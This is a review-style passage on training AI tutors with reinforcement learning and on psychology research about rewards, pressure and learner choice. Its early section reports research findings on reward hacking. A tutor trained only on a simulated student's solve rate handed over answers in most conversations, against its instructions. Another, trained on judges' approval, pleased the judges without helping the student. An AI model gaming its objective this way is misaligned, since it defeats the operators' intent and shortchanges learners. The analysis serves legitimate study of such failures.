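The researchers choose *λ*, the size of the penalty for a conversation the judges reject. If the student solves the problem on six of eight attempts, the solve rate is 0.75. With *λ* at 0.75, the tutor then earns 0.75 for a conversation the judges accept and 0 for one they reject. With *λ* at zero, it earns 0.75 either way. The program simulates eight conversations about each problem and adjusts the tutor towards those that scored above the average of the eight.

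### Goodhart's law in a trained tutor

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Before anyone optimizes for it, a student's success after a tutoring session is a reasonable sign that the tutor taught her something. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors to increase that success, with penalties of different sizes, and recorded the results. The teaching score in the table comes from a separate model that played no part in the training.

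| Training | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the answer | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Solve rate only (*λ* = 0) | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Solve rate with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Solve rate with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Judges' approval only | 7.6 | 3.4% | 3.9 |

The tutor trained only on the solve rate more than tripled the student's improvement by giving away the answer in nine out of ten conversations. It either stated the solution outright or left the student a step as trivial as "2+3=?". Its instructions prohibited this, but the student could read the conversation while answering, so giving away the answer was the easiest way to raise the solve rate.

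The bottom row of the table shows a tutor trained on the opposite target, the judges' approval alone. It rarely gave away answers, but it helped the student less than the untrained model did. Judges' approval is also a measure, and a tutor can satisfy it with questions that look like good teaching but don't help the student.

Every student in this experiment was a language model, so we can't infer from the table how much a child would have learned from any of these tutors. The results still show that the first link can be strong, because the same model with the same instructions either tutored students or just gave them answers, depending on one number in its reward.

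### A stricter test

Macina and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier experiment, changed the test. After the conversation their simulated student faces a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story, and it can see only its own side of the conversation. The reward is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) / (1 − solve rate before)

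A student who goes from 40% to 55% on problems the tutor didn't cover has gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so the tutor scores 0.25. Telling the student the answer to the tutored problem no longer raises the score, because the student is tested on different problems and can't see the tutor's messages during the test.

When Macina and colleagues trained their smallest model with this reward alone, it still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. A version that they also penalized for giving away solutions did so in 31%, and the gain was about the same. The new test had removed the advantage of giving answers without making it a disadvantage, so training did not discourage the habit. They ran this comparison only once. Their largest model, trained with the full reward, gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, the same rate as before training.

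The full reward didn't specify how to teach, apart from a ban on handing over solutions, so changes in the largest tutor's style give some idea of what the objective favours. Requests that the student justify a step rose from 9.0% to 21.8% of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. Explanations fell from 18.5% to 3.9%.

After training, the tutor completely stopped asking the student to work independently. For learners' autonomy, this may be the most important result in the study, because working without help is how students practise managing their own learning. Good teachers withdraw their help as a student improves, but the benefit appears over several problems. The reward didn't penalize independent work, but each training conversation ended after one problem, too early for that benefit to count.

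Developers can write such aims into the reward. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to score each conversation on eight dimensions, including emotional support and whether the tutor gets students to think about their own thinking. The score for prompting this reflection rose from 37.0 to 82.6 out of 100 after training. A small penalty for long conversations slightly discourages patience, though the trained tutor's conversations were longer on average than the original model's. But the judge scores what the tutor does in a transcript, and a student may obediently answer reflective questions even if she never asks herself such questions.

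The simulated student is also part of the objective. Adak and colleagues warn that if a simulator is easy to exploit, training can reward the wrong behaviour without anyone noticing. *StudentSim* (2026) tries to fix this with a purpose-trained simulator. In a small chess demonstration, a reward based on that simulator produced a better tutor than one based on GPT-5.4 playing the student. The simulator represents students in general, so the tutor doesn't adapt to one person's quirks during training. Macina and colleagues also acknowledge that language models lack the emotional states of human learners. A simulated student therefore can't resent being pushed, and a reward based on its answers can't measure whether a learner feels autonomous.

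### Companies and schools around the algorithm

An algorithm's objective is usually narrower than the aims of the people who run it. The objective of Duolingo's reminder algorithm is a count of lessons, but the company judged the algorithm by wider measures. vicki's *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits* lists these as daily active users, total lessons completed, and the share of users who came back a given number of days later. The algorithm could have raised lesson counts and still failed on the other measures, for instance by annoying people into turning off their notifications.

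The company's own goals rank above these measures. In February, Duolingo (2026) announced that it was "deliberately prioritizing user growth and teaching better". Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q4 / FY 2025* (2026) lists daily active users first among its highlights, with a rise from 40.5 to 52.7 million in a year. By the third quarter of 2026 the figure was 64.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026), and the company had set aside $11.4 million for a company-wide bonus that depends on growth in daily users. Pulse 2.0 reports that management partly credits a one-time "Streak Revival" campaign for the year's faster growth.

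The two priorities can support each other, since people who notice that they are learning have a reason to return. But the bonus gives staff a direct reason to care about daily use. A feature that brings people back daily but teaches them nothing extra helps towards the bonus, while one that teaches people so well that they need fewer sessions may not. The bonus is an incentive for staff, though, and doesn't show that the software picks a learner's next exercise to maximize daily use.

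Schools and teachers add their own objectives. Someone has to set the mastery threshold, for example, and lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 would let the student in the fractions example finish after two correct answers instead of three. If a head teacher asks every class to use the tutor for thirty minutes a week, minutes become a target even if the algorithm ignores them, and pupils may feel pressure that no developer intended. A teacher can also weaken an engagement objective, without changing the code, by telling her class to ignore their streaks.

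However, papers and company statements can't show whether learners feel controlled. Duolingo's records, for example, don't distinguish a user who was glad of the reminder from one who dreaded losing a streak if both converted within two hours.

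## Experiments on rewards, pressure and choice in human-led instruction

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested whether rewards and pressure reduce people's interest in an activity. In nearly all of these experiments, a person gave the reward or taught the lesson. The experiments mainly provide evidence about the third link in the chain, from felt control to lower intrinsic motivation. A few also show what happens when a teacher has to raise a metric.

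### The free-choice design

*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019) traces the free-choice measure to experiments that Edward Deci published in 1971. In the usual design, an experimenter gives people a task most of them enjoy, such as a puzzle, and promises a reward to a random half. After everyone has worked on it for a while, the experimenter finds a reason to leave the room, and an observer times how long each person continues the task when nobody is asking or paying them to do it.

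Suppose that in a free period of 480 seconds, people who never had a reward spend an average of 240 seconds on the puzzle, and people who had one spend 190. If the standard deviation is 125 seconds, the effect size is (190 − 240) / 125, or −0.40.

The reward has stopped by the time the free period begins, so a participant who ignores the puzzle then can't simply be distracted by the thought of winning something. But she may think the job is over and still like puzzles as much as before. The free period also tends to come within minutes of the reward, so it doesn't show how long a loss of interest lasts.

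Deci, Vallerand and colleagues (1991) reviewed the early results. Students who received money, prizes or "good-player" awards for an interesting activity tended to be less interested in it once the rewards stopped than students who had done it without a reward. Deadlines, imposed goals, competition and surveillance also lowered intrinsic motivation. Each has a rough counterpart in learning software: a countdown, a daily target, a league table and a log of every answer.

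### Averages across the reward experiments

Deci, Koestner and Ryan pooled 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Lehtivuori pooled 142 randomized laboratory experiments in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (2023), a doctoral thesis at the University of Turku. The table shows the effect sizes from both reviews for free-choice behaviour and self-reported interest.

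| Reward | Free choice, 1999 | Free choice, 2023 | Reported interest, 1999 | Reported interest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 | −0.16 |
| For finishing | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 | Not significant |
| For doing well | −0.28 | −0.24 | Not significant | +0.11 |
| Praise and other positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.26 |

If results follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.40 means the average person rewarded for taking part showed less interest than about 66% of unrewarded people. This is a moderate effect that would matter if it lasted. The two analyses have very similar results, but they probably share many experiments, and Lehtivuori deliberately followed the steps of the earlier one.

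The newer analysis also supports two more specific predictions of cognitive evaluation theory. Rewards had no significant effect on free-choice behaviour when people didn't expect them (−0.04) or received them regardless of what they did (0.10).

The gap between behaviour and questionnaires is harder to explain. People rewarded for taking part were much less likely to continue, yet they said they liked the activity almost as much as everyone else did. Perhaps questionnaires are not sensitive enough to detect a loss of interest, or perhaps some participants treated the pause as the end of a job. Rewards for doing well slightly raised reported interest but lowered free-choice behaviour, so advocates and critics of mastery badges could both cite the same thesis. If the behavioural measure is the better one, a company that surveys its users about enjoyment would miss most of the harm.

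In the 1999 analysis, tangible rewards tended to harm children more than college students, and praise tended to help children less. Both results count against reward schemes in school software, since its users are mostly children.

Most of the experimental rewards, however, were things like money or prizes. A green ring or a streak count has no cash value and shows what the learner has done, so it falls somewhere between a prize and praise. The average effects of prizes and praise have opposite signs, so applying either average to a digital reward is risky.

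The harm is harder to find outside the laboratory. Lehtivuori found no overall association between rewards and intrinsic motivation at work in 42 samples of employees. The correlation between performance pay and intrinsic motivation was 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1, but results varied greatly between studies. The correlation was −0.10 when employees saw the pay as more controlling than informative.

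Part of the reason may be that the two kinds of study measure different things. Experimenters measure interest in one task just after the reward arrives, while employees in a workplace survey answer questions about a whole job, perhaps months before the bonus. Learning software has features of both settings. A badge appears within a second of the answer, as in an experiment, but the learner returns week after week, like an employee.

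### The dispute over the averages

In 1994 the psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled about 100 studies and concluded that, overall, rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) quote Cameron and Pierce's advice that teachers have "no reason to resist implementing incentive systems in the classroom". Cameron and Pierce also wanted psychologists to abandon cognitive evaluation theory.

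Cameron and Pierce (1996), in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, replied to several critics that rewards harm intrinsic motivation only under a narrow set of conditions, which are easy to avoid. Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, drew the same conclusion from a quarter-century of research. Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001), in *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, complained that Cameron had found no fault with their analysis and had instead produced her group's fourth meta-analysis, along with a fourth theory to explain it.

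Much of the disagreement is about which studies to average together. Cameron and Pierce's original analysis combined interesting tasks with dull ones. A reward can't reduce interest that people never had, and it may persuade them to try something they would otherwise avoid. Suppose rewards lower motivation by 0.4 on interesting tasks and raise it by 0.4 on dull ones. An average over equal numbers of each would be zero, which would hide both effects.

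When Cameron's group later separated interesting tasks from dull ones, they did find that rewards caused harm on interesting tasks if the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people did. Rewards helped on dull tasks. By then the two camps agreed about more than their language suggests. Both would worry about giving a pupil who already enjoys fractions a prize merely for logging in, but neither would expect a prize to do much harm to a pupil who finds fractions tedious.

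The two groups still disagreed about standards. Deci and his colleagues treat rewards for good performance as one category. Cameron, Pierce and Eisenberger separate rewards for meeting a vague standard, such as doing well, from rewards for meeting a definite one, such as solving four problems out of six. They expect the second kind to do no harm or even some good. This is the part of the dispute most relevant to adaptive platforms, because a mastery threshold is about as definite as a standard can be.

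Whether a reward appears to raise or lower intrinsic motivation also depends on the comparison group. Gagne and Deci describe a 1983 experiment by Ryan, Valerie Mims and Richard Koestner, who gave people a reward for high-quality work in a supportive way. These people ended up with more intrinsic motivation than those who got neither reward nor feedback, but less than those who got equally positive feedback and no reward.

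A tutor can always tell learners they did well without giving them a badge, so the useful comparison for a designer is between a badge and a sentence with the same information. The experiment's results support using the sentence.

### Choice

In *The effects of choice on intrinsic motivation and related outcomes* (2008), Erika Patall and colleagues pooled 41 studies of choice. Having a choice raised people's intrinsic motivation, effort, performance and sense of competence. The effect on intrinsic motivation was larger for children than for adults.

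Choice had a stronger effect on intrinsic motivation when it did not affect the instruction (picking the names in a word problem would be an example). The effect was weaker when people chose between activities, versions of a task or options that affect what they learn.

This is convenient for anyone building an adaptive platform, because the fractions student could name the characters in her problems while the algorithm still chose every problem. She might enjoy the session more without making less progress. Kirschner and van Merriënboer's complaint that novices choose badly doesn't apply, because a character's name doesn't affect what she studies. But naming characters gives her no practice in deciding what to study, so a tutor could make her feel more autonomous this way without making her better able to direct her own learning.

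Patall and colleagues also found that choice had a stronger effect when people made two to four choices in succession, and when no reward followed. A program that lets a learner choose and then rewards her with gems may therefore lose some of the benefit.

The benefit of choice depends on what it is compared with. Choice looked best against the most controlling conditions. It also did well in yoked designs, in which each person without a choice gets whatever a partner picked. Yoking ensures that both groups do the same tasks, but the person who chose gets something she wanted and her partner may not, so the design can't fully separate the pleasure of choosing from the pleasure of getting one's preference. An ordinary tutor that picks a suitable problem is less controlling than an experimenter who orders people about, so adding choice to such a tutor would probably help less than these experiments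 suggest.

### Teachers responsible for their pupils' scores

Two experiments come especially close to the situation of a tutor that optimizes a metric. In both, researchers pressured the teachers and observed the effect on the students.

In 1982 Deci, Spiegel, Ryan and two colleagues told some teachers that they were responsible for making sure their students performed up to standards, and told others that there were no performance standards. Teachers in the first group talked more, criticized more, gave more commands and allowed less choice.

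*Controlling Teaching Strategies* (Flink, Boggiano and Barrett, 1990) reports that in the 1982 experiment, the controlling teachers' students solved more problems during the lesson but fewer without help. The controlling teachers would therefore have ranked higher on total problems solved. The 1991 review by Deci and colleagues reports that students did less well when their teachers became more controlling, but in the 1982 experiment this was true only of the problems students solved alone.

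In the 1982 experiment, students played the teachers, and nobody tested the learners after the lesson. Flink and colleagues therefore recruited fifteen fourth-grade teachers in Colorado and 267 of their pupils. The researchers told seven teachers that their job was "simply to help the students learn how to solve the problems". They told the other eight to ensure that the children performed well, reminded them that it was a teacher's responsibility to get students up to standard, and added that the children should be able to do well if tested.

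Each teacher then spent ten minutes with groups of about five children, working on anagrams and on putting pictures in order to tell a story. Back at their desks, the children tried new anagrams, new picture stories and a spatial task they hadn't been taught. The experimenter who ran this test didn't know what the teacher had heard, and neither did the coders who watched videotapes of thirteen of the teachers.

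| Measure | Teachers told to help | Teachers told to get results | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on new anagrams | 2.42 | 1.82 | Yes |
| Score on new picture stories | 6.16 | 5.70 | No |
| Score on the untaught spatial task | 4.74 | 4.39 | Borderline |
| Teacher's hints per minute | 0.65 | 1.04 | Yes |
| Minutes of independent work, out of five | 2.4 | 1.3 | No |
| Coders' rating of teacher's competence, out of 7 | 6.21 | 6.39 | Borderline |
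| Pupils willing to stay after school for more | 54% | 46% | No |

Pupils of the pressured teachers scored a quarter lower on the anagrams once they had to work alone. Yet the coders found those teachers more interested and enthusiastic, and thought the children liked them more. A head teacher watching the lessons might well have praised the teachers whose pupils learned less. People who rate a chatbot's replies could make the same mistake, since a lively reply with a useful hint looks like good teaching. Macina and colleagues make a similar point about training tutors on ratings of single replies.

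The experiment provides much weaker evidence about motivation. Pupils in the two groups liked the tasks about equally. Flink and colleagues had expected a difference, and they suggest that a better question or a larger sample might have revealed one. They had also planned to ask the children whether they felt controlled, but dropped the question for fear of harming the children's relationship with a teacher they would have all year. The experiment therefore found a loss of unaided performance but did not test whether feeling controlled made pupils lose interest.

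It is also unclear how the pressure lowered scores. No single teacher behaviour, including the number of hints given, predicted the children's scores. Scores were low only when a teacher was both under pressure and visibly controlling. This pattern rests on thirteen teachers and narrowly misses statistical significance in the simpler of two analyses. If anything, pupils of controlling teachers who were not under pressure did slightly better. Flink and colleagues infer that children respond to the purpose they sense behind an instruction, so the same instruction can seem like guidance from one teacher and pressure from another.

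Reeve and Jang (2006) used the 1982 set-up with 72 pairs of teachers and students to find out which behaviours students experience as controlling. Raters scored videotapes of ten-minute lessons for eleven behaviours expected to support autonomy and ten expected to thwart it. Only eight of the eleven and six of the ten were related to students' feelings as expected. The study may have been too small to detect the other seven. Still, specialists may have been wrong about a third of the list even for a teacher and student in the same room, so it is unsafe to call a streak or a progress ring controlling just because it resembles a behaviour on such a list.

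Teachers often adopt a controlling style because of pressure from above. Reeve (2009) calls the style understandable because teachers feel pressured into it. Teachers' expectations of their students can have the same effect. Deci and colleagues' 1991 review describes an experiment in which Luc Pelletier and Robert Vallerand told teachers, at random, either that their students were interested in puzzles for their own sake or that they cared about outside rewards. Teachers who expected students to care only about rewards controlled them more, and those students then showed little intrinsic motivation. An AI tutor that wrongly classes a learner as disengaged, and responds with more reminders and targets, could likewise cause the learner to disengage.

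### Reading under pressure

Wendy Grolnick and Ryan measured pressure, interest and learning together in *Autonomy in Children's Learning* (1987). Ninety-one fifth-graders read a text under one of three sets of instructions. One group received controlling instructions to learn the text and expected a test. A second group also had to learn it, but the experimenters put no pressure on them. The third group was asked only to read it.

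Both groups of children who had to learn the text memorized more facts than the children who simply read it. But the children given controlling instructions felt more pressure, showed less interest and understood the ideas less well than children in either of the other groups. About eight days later, they had also forgotten more of the facts.

A quick quiz on the day would not have shown any of this, because the pressured children would have scored about as well as the others who had to learn the text, and better than those who just read it. A tutor that adjusted its methods to such a quiz would have no reason to drop the pressure. To detect the effects of pressure, it would need to ask about ideas or quiz the children the following week.

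The results for children who were required to learn but not pressured are the most encouraging for AI tutors. These children gained the extra facts and kept their interest, even though an adult had set the goal. The harm therefore seems to have come from the pressure, and a program with a firm mastery standard might avoid it. However, the follow-up tested memory, so it can't show whether the pressured children's interest in reading recovered.

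### A school year instead of ten minutes

Most of these sessions were short, but a pupil may use the same maths program for a whole school year. Surveys of ordinary classes cover similar periods. *Need Support and Need Thwarting* (Howard, Slemp and Wang, 2024) pooled 637 samples with 388,912 people. Pupils tended to perform better, engage more and report better well-being when teachers supported their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Teaching that frustrated these needs was mostly associated with the opposite.

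Howard and colleagues warn that correlations like these can't establish causation. There is also direct evidence that pupils affect how teachers teach. In a 1982 experiment that Deci and colleagues describe in their review, Beth Jelsma had accomplices act as students who were fidgety in some lessons and attentive in others. Teachers were more controlling when the students fidgeted, so bored pupils in a real classroom may provoke controlling teaching as well as suffer from it.

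An earlier meta-analysis by Howard and others (2021) found that intrinsic motivation was most closely related to enjoyment and vitality, while engagement and persistence were related mainly to identified regulation, where a pupil works because she values the result. Both kinds of motivation were related to grades. A girl who is bored by fractions but wants to be an engineer may therefore keep going, and a tutor that measured only her enjoyment would underestimate her prospects.

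The needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness together account for 38% of the variation in pupils' intrinsic motivation, according to Bureau and colleagues. Competence contributes 42% of that explained variation, autonomy 39% and relatedness 18%. For identified regulation, competence has a wider lead, with 44% against 30% for autonomy. These shares are less precise than they look because competence and autonomy have a correlation of 0.77, so few pupils feel one without the other.

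An adaptive platform could create more such pupils by helping a struggling child become capable while making her decisions for her. The surveys can't predict how she would fare, because in ordinary classes support for autonomy and a sense of competence tend to go together.

The link with teaching style may also be weaker than it seems. Bureau and colleagues found a correlation of 0.48 between teachers' autonomy support and pupils' intrinsic motivation, but it could be nearer 0.29 after correcting for possible unpublished studies.

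### A controlling lesson that increased autonomous motivation

*Executing Learning Activities and Autonomy-Supportive Instructions Enhance Autonomous Motivation* (Hinnersmann, Hoier and Dutke, 2020) reports a German experiment in which motivation moved in a direction that self-determination theory didn't predict. During an hour-long music lesson, 172 pupils in fifth to seventh grade made rhythms by clapping, stamping and using their voices. The same experimenter taught every class.

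In some classes she explained what the exercises were good for, invited suggestions and accepted it when a pupil didn't want to perform. In others she gave no reasons, took no suggestions, used words such as "must" and warned that the exercises would fail unless everyone concentrated. Before, during and after the exercises, pupils wrote down why they were doing them and how much each reason mattered. The researchers turned the answers into an index ranging from −17.5 (wholly controlled motivation) to 17.5 (wholly autonomous motivation).

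| Style of lesson | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy-supportive | 6.73 | 8.67 | 7.32 |
| Controlling | −1.61 | 3.15 | 1.95 |

Hinnersmann and colleagues had predicted a rise under supportive teaching and none under controlling teaching, but the only significant rise came in the controlling lessons. The supportive classes were still ahead at every point, and their pupils were more absorbed in the exercises and more interested in doing another similar lesson. However, the gap was widest after the introduction, before the clapping began, and had shrunk by about a third by the end.

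One possible reason is that the pupils in the controlling lessons started lower and had more room to rise. Another is that the pupils were beginners who could probably hear themselves improving, and this sense of competence may have made the teacher's manner matter less. If so, a controlling tutor might do little harm to a novice who is improving quickly but more once her progress slows.

Hinnersmann and colleagues also consider cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions and attitudes conflict. A pupil who doesn't want to clap but has to can ease the discomfort by deciding that clapping is fun or useful. Her answers would then be a poor guide to whether she would clap if given the choice, and the experiment had no free-choice period to check. The analysis also treats the 172 pupils as independent cases although whole classes shared a lesson, so the results are less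 certain than the sample size suggests.

A newer trial is better designed in this respect and lasted much longer. Chen (2026), in *Effects of Autonomy-Supportive Music Instruction on Student Wellness*, randomly assigned whole university music classes in China to one of two teaching styles for eight weeks and accounted for the grouping in the analysis. Instructors in the autonomy-supportive classes first attended a one-day workshop on offering choices, explaining the purpose of technical exercises and giving feedback without pressure. The other classes had the same curriculum and the usual teaching.

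Among the 612 students in the final analysis, those with trained instructors reported more autonomous motivation and greater satisfaction of their psychological needs. Both were associated with better well-being at the end of the course. One day of training can change how students experience an unchanged curriculum. This is relevant to AI tutors because a developer could likewise rewrite a tutor's messages without changing its exercises. But Chen measured motivation only once, in the fourth week, so there is no baseline for comparison and no evidence that the gain lasted beyond the course.

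### From teachers to software

In all of this research, people did the controlling, but a program could easily copy some of what they did. In the laboratory studies that Deci and colleagues reviewed in 1991, the effects of both rewards and praise depended on the experimenter's wording. Rewards normally harm motivation, but they left it intact or raised it when the wording was relaxed and acknowledged competence. A program can display pressuring or relaxed wording, and a researcher could test the effect by changing one sentence on the screen.

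Other parts of a teacher's influence may not carry over to an AI tutor. A child may work because she wants her teacher's approval or fears disappointing him, and many children will care less about disappointing a program. If Flink and colleagues are right that children react to the purpose behind an instruction, much of their reaction to the software also depends on whose purpose they see behind it. They might see nobody's, their teacher's if he grades them on the work, or that of a company that wants them to keep using its product.

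These differences suggest that pupils feel less pressure from a sentence on a screen than from the same sentence from a teacher. But an AI tutor can react to every answer, which a teacher with 25 pupils can't do. Even if each reaction exerts only mild pressure, the pressure might add up over a year, or pupils might soon stop noticing it. Experiments lasting ten minutes or an hour can't show which happens.

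The loss of unaided performance seems more likely to carry over to AI tutoring than the loss of interest, because it may not depend on how pupils feel about whoever teaches them. The teachers who had to get results gave a hint every minute or so and seem to have left less time for independent work. Macina and colleagues' largest tutor, trained to raise a simulated student's later scores, stopped prompting the student to work independently altogether.

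## Experiments on who chooses the task in adaptive tutors

Experiments with human teachers can't show how a child reacts when software chooses her next task. Only a few experiments have varied who chooses the task in adaptive software, and fewer have also measured motivation. The most direct is a trial of ZPDES, the KidLearn algorithm that favours exercises on which a child's success rate is rising.

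### The KidLearn trial

In *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024) compared ZPDES with a fixed sequence of 27 activities ordered by a specialist in maths teaching. They analysed results from 265 children aged 7 and 8, in 24 classes at 11 primary schools around Bordeaux. The children practised sums with coins and notes for about 90 minutes in total, over four sessions in two weeks. Those on the fixed sequence moved to the next activity once they got three out of four exercises right, so children in both versions could go at their own pace.

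About half the children in each version also picked which of two objects an exercise would be about before they started it. Their pick did not affect the type or difficulty of the exercise, so nobody in any of the four groups decided what to practise.

The children took a 20-item test at the start and another at the end. The average score rose from 6.74 to 9.38 with the adaptive sequence and from 6.83 to 8.36 with the fixed sequence, so the gain was about 1.1 items larger with the adaptive sequence. Clément and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.35, which is far too small for a test like this, so they are probably standard errors. If so, the advantage is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

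Learners who could choose objects gained more than those who couldn't in the adaptive version but less in the fixed one, a result that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Clément and colleagues suggest that the choice was a distraction without a good sequence of exercises. The follow-up comparison they report was between the two groups that had a choice, so it tests the algorithm and can't confirm that choosing helped.

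The paper also contains an apparent error. An F value compares the size of an effect with chance variation, and the printed values for these two results, 40.1 and 17.3, are much too large for the printed p-values. The F values can be recalculated from the printed effect sizes (η², the share of variation an effect explains) and the 261 degrees of freedom:

F = 261 × *η*² / (1 − *η*²)

The *η*² values of 0.034 for the adaptive sequence and 0.015 for its interaction with choice imply F values of about 9.2 and 4.0. These fit the printed p-values of 0.003 and 0.049, so probably the printed F values are wrong and the conclusions stand.

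### Motivation in the trial

According to the abstract, adding choice to ZPDES enhanced intrinsic motivation, but the results in the body of the paper are weaker. Neither the algorithm nor the choice had a significant effect on motivation scores, although the effect of choice came close (p = 0.064). Children with the adaptive sequence and a choice averaged 15.4 out of 21, compared with 13.7 for children with neither, but that difference was significant only before correction for multiple comparisons.

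Choice did make the sessions more pleasant. Several times a session, the children moved a slider between "the worst time of my life" and "the best time of my life". The children who picked objects averaged a total of 426 out of 600, and the others averaged 339. This fits Patall and colleagues' finding that choices that don't affect instruction have the strongest effect on motivation.

The motivation score is hard to interpret because it seems to add controlled motives to autonomous ones. Children answered yes or no to 21 reasons for playing. Some were about enjoying the game or liking to learn new things, but others were about feeling ashamed not to try or doing as they were told. The maximum score was 21, so each "yes" apparently earned a point. Playing out of shame or obedience would then raise a child's score, and the total could easily miss the shift between the two kinds of motive that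 self-determination theory predicts.

The trial doesn't clearly support the learning progress hypothesis either. If progress is rewarding in itself, the children who learned most should have been the most motivated, particularly with an algorithm designed around progress. The correlation between test gains and motivation was only 0.07 with ZPDES and no choice, compared with 0.27 with ZPDES and a choice and 0.29 with the fixed sequence and no choice, but the differences between groups were not significant.

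Clément and colleagues assigned whole classes to the versions but analysed the children as if they were independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They also excluded 147 of the 414 children who took the first test, because these children had missed a session or the final test. The study had no free-choice measure and no follow-up.

The trial is still mildly reassuring. Children learned more from a tutor that maximized their progress, and there was no sign that it made them less motivated. But 90 minutes is too short for much resentment or boredom to build up, and the tutor was compared with another sequence that the children hadn't chosen.

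### Adaptive sequencing in a Python course

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer trial, which was part of a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei, Taiwan. Of the 1,047 students who took part, the main analysis included 770, after exclusions for reasons such as dropping out or cheating. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) covered the trial in July as evidence that choosing the right practice problems may matter more than how a chatbot explains things.

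All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until they had made a real effort. Half of them, chosen at random, got practice problems in a fixed order, from easy to hard within each module. For the others, an algorithm chose among four levels of difficulty. It estimated a student's starting level, learning speed and likely ceiling, partly from how many serious attempts she needed and how she used the chatbot. It then simulated many sequences of problems, found the one with the best predicted performance, and gave her the first problem in it.

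Students with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 SD higher on the final exam, which was on paper with no devices allowed. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). Chung and colleagues equate the average gain with six to nine months of schooling, though Chung told The Hechinger Report that this was "not a perfect estimate".

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive sequence spent around three minutes longer on each. In the statistical analysis, extra time and extra attempts accounted for nearly all of the gain. Chung and colleagues describe this as greater engagement, though they caution that the analysis may not show cause and effect. The extra time also may not reflect interest, because the adaptive group got harder problems on average, which would take longer even for a bored student.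 According to The Hechinger Report, the students had also volunteered and were working for a certificate they could use in college applications, so they had reasons to persist whether or not they enjoyed the work.

The students' use of the chatbot is more encouraging for autonomy. A language model rated the conversations, giving high marks for seeking explanations and low marks for seeking answers, and the adaptive group scored higher. Students who get problems at the right level may have less need to ask for the solution. If so, a tutor that chooses problems for students could help them make better decisions about how to use the chatbot.

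Chung argues for letting the tutor choose because students "usually don't know what they don't know", and Kirschner and van Merriënboer make much the same case. Neither the Python trial nor KidLearn can show whether a tutor chooses better than the learner would, because both compare an adaptive sequence with a fixed one.

### Average effects of tutoring systems

*Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (Leite, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 18 experiments on 11 tutoring systems in American schools, and gives some idea of what learners would lose without these tutors. The average effect on achievement was 0.271, which would put the average pupil with a tutor above about 61% of the comparison group. The table shows how the effect varied.

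| Experiments or measures | Effect size | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.271 | Yes |
| Tests the researchers wrote | 0.483 | No |
| Standardized tests | 0.200 | Yes |
| Tested immediately afterwards | 0.460 | Yes |
| Tested at the end of the school year | 0.155 | Yes |
| Used for more than six months | 0.110 | No |
| Systems with hints on request | 0.316 | Yes |
| Systems with automatic hints | 0.337 | No |

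Half of the 77 results come from a single reading tutor, so the averages may not describe maths platforms well. The effect may be small in the longest studies because pupils grew tired of their tutors, or because those studies differed in their tests, pupils or systems.

Either the pupil or the software can also decide when she needs a hint, which is a smaller decision than which problem to do. Systems that let pupils ask for hints had nearly the same average effect as systems that gave hints when a pupil was struggling. Leaving the decision to pupils therefore had no obvious disadvantage, although the comparison is between different systems, some of which may offer both kinds of hint. A chatbot can give much more help than a hint, and in Dai and colleagues' trial, help on request reduced autonomy among lower achievers.

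### Giving learners control

*Learner-Control Effects* (Niemiec, Sikorski and Walberg, 1996) pooled 24 studies of learner control in educational software and found a small negative effect on average, so a typical student would have done slightly better without control. Several earlier reviews had concluded that control worked less well for younger and less able students.

*Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (Karich, Burns and Maki, 2014) found that learner control had practically no effect on average (0.05) across 18 newer studies. The effect was moderate in history and social studies courses. It was somewhat larger for behaviour than for academic results, though small for both. Education Week (2014) notes that only eight of the studies included school-age pupils, so the average is a weak guide to the effect on that age group.

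An effect near zero counts against the expectation that control improves learning, but also against the fear that learners will do badly if left to choose. If learners enjoy having control and learn as much with it, designers have a reason to provide it. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) offers some support for this in its research review, which cites studies where control increased engagement and satisfaction even when it barely improved performance.

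The average warrants caution for two reasons. "Control" in this research can mean control over pace, order or content, and one of these could help learners while another harms them. Also, a student loses little by ignoring a mediocre fixed sequence, but might lose the advantage that the KidLearn children and the Python beginners had by ignoring a good adaptive one.

### Shared control

Shared control divides the choice of task between tutor and learner. Long and Aleven (2014), in *Gamification of Joint Student/System Control over Problem Selection*, tested a version with 267 middle-school students learning to solve linear equations. The tutor selected a type of problem to suit the student, who then picked a problem of that type. For instance, a student who was ready for equations with brackets could choose which of them to solve.

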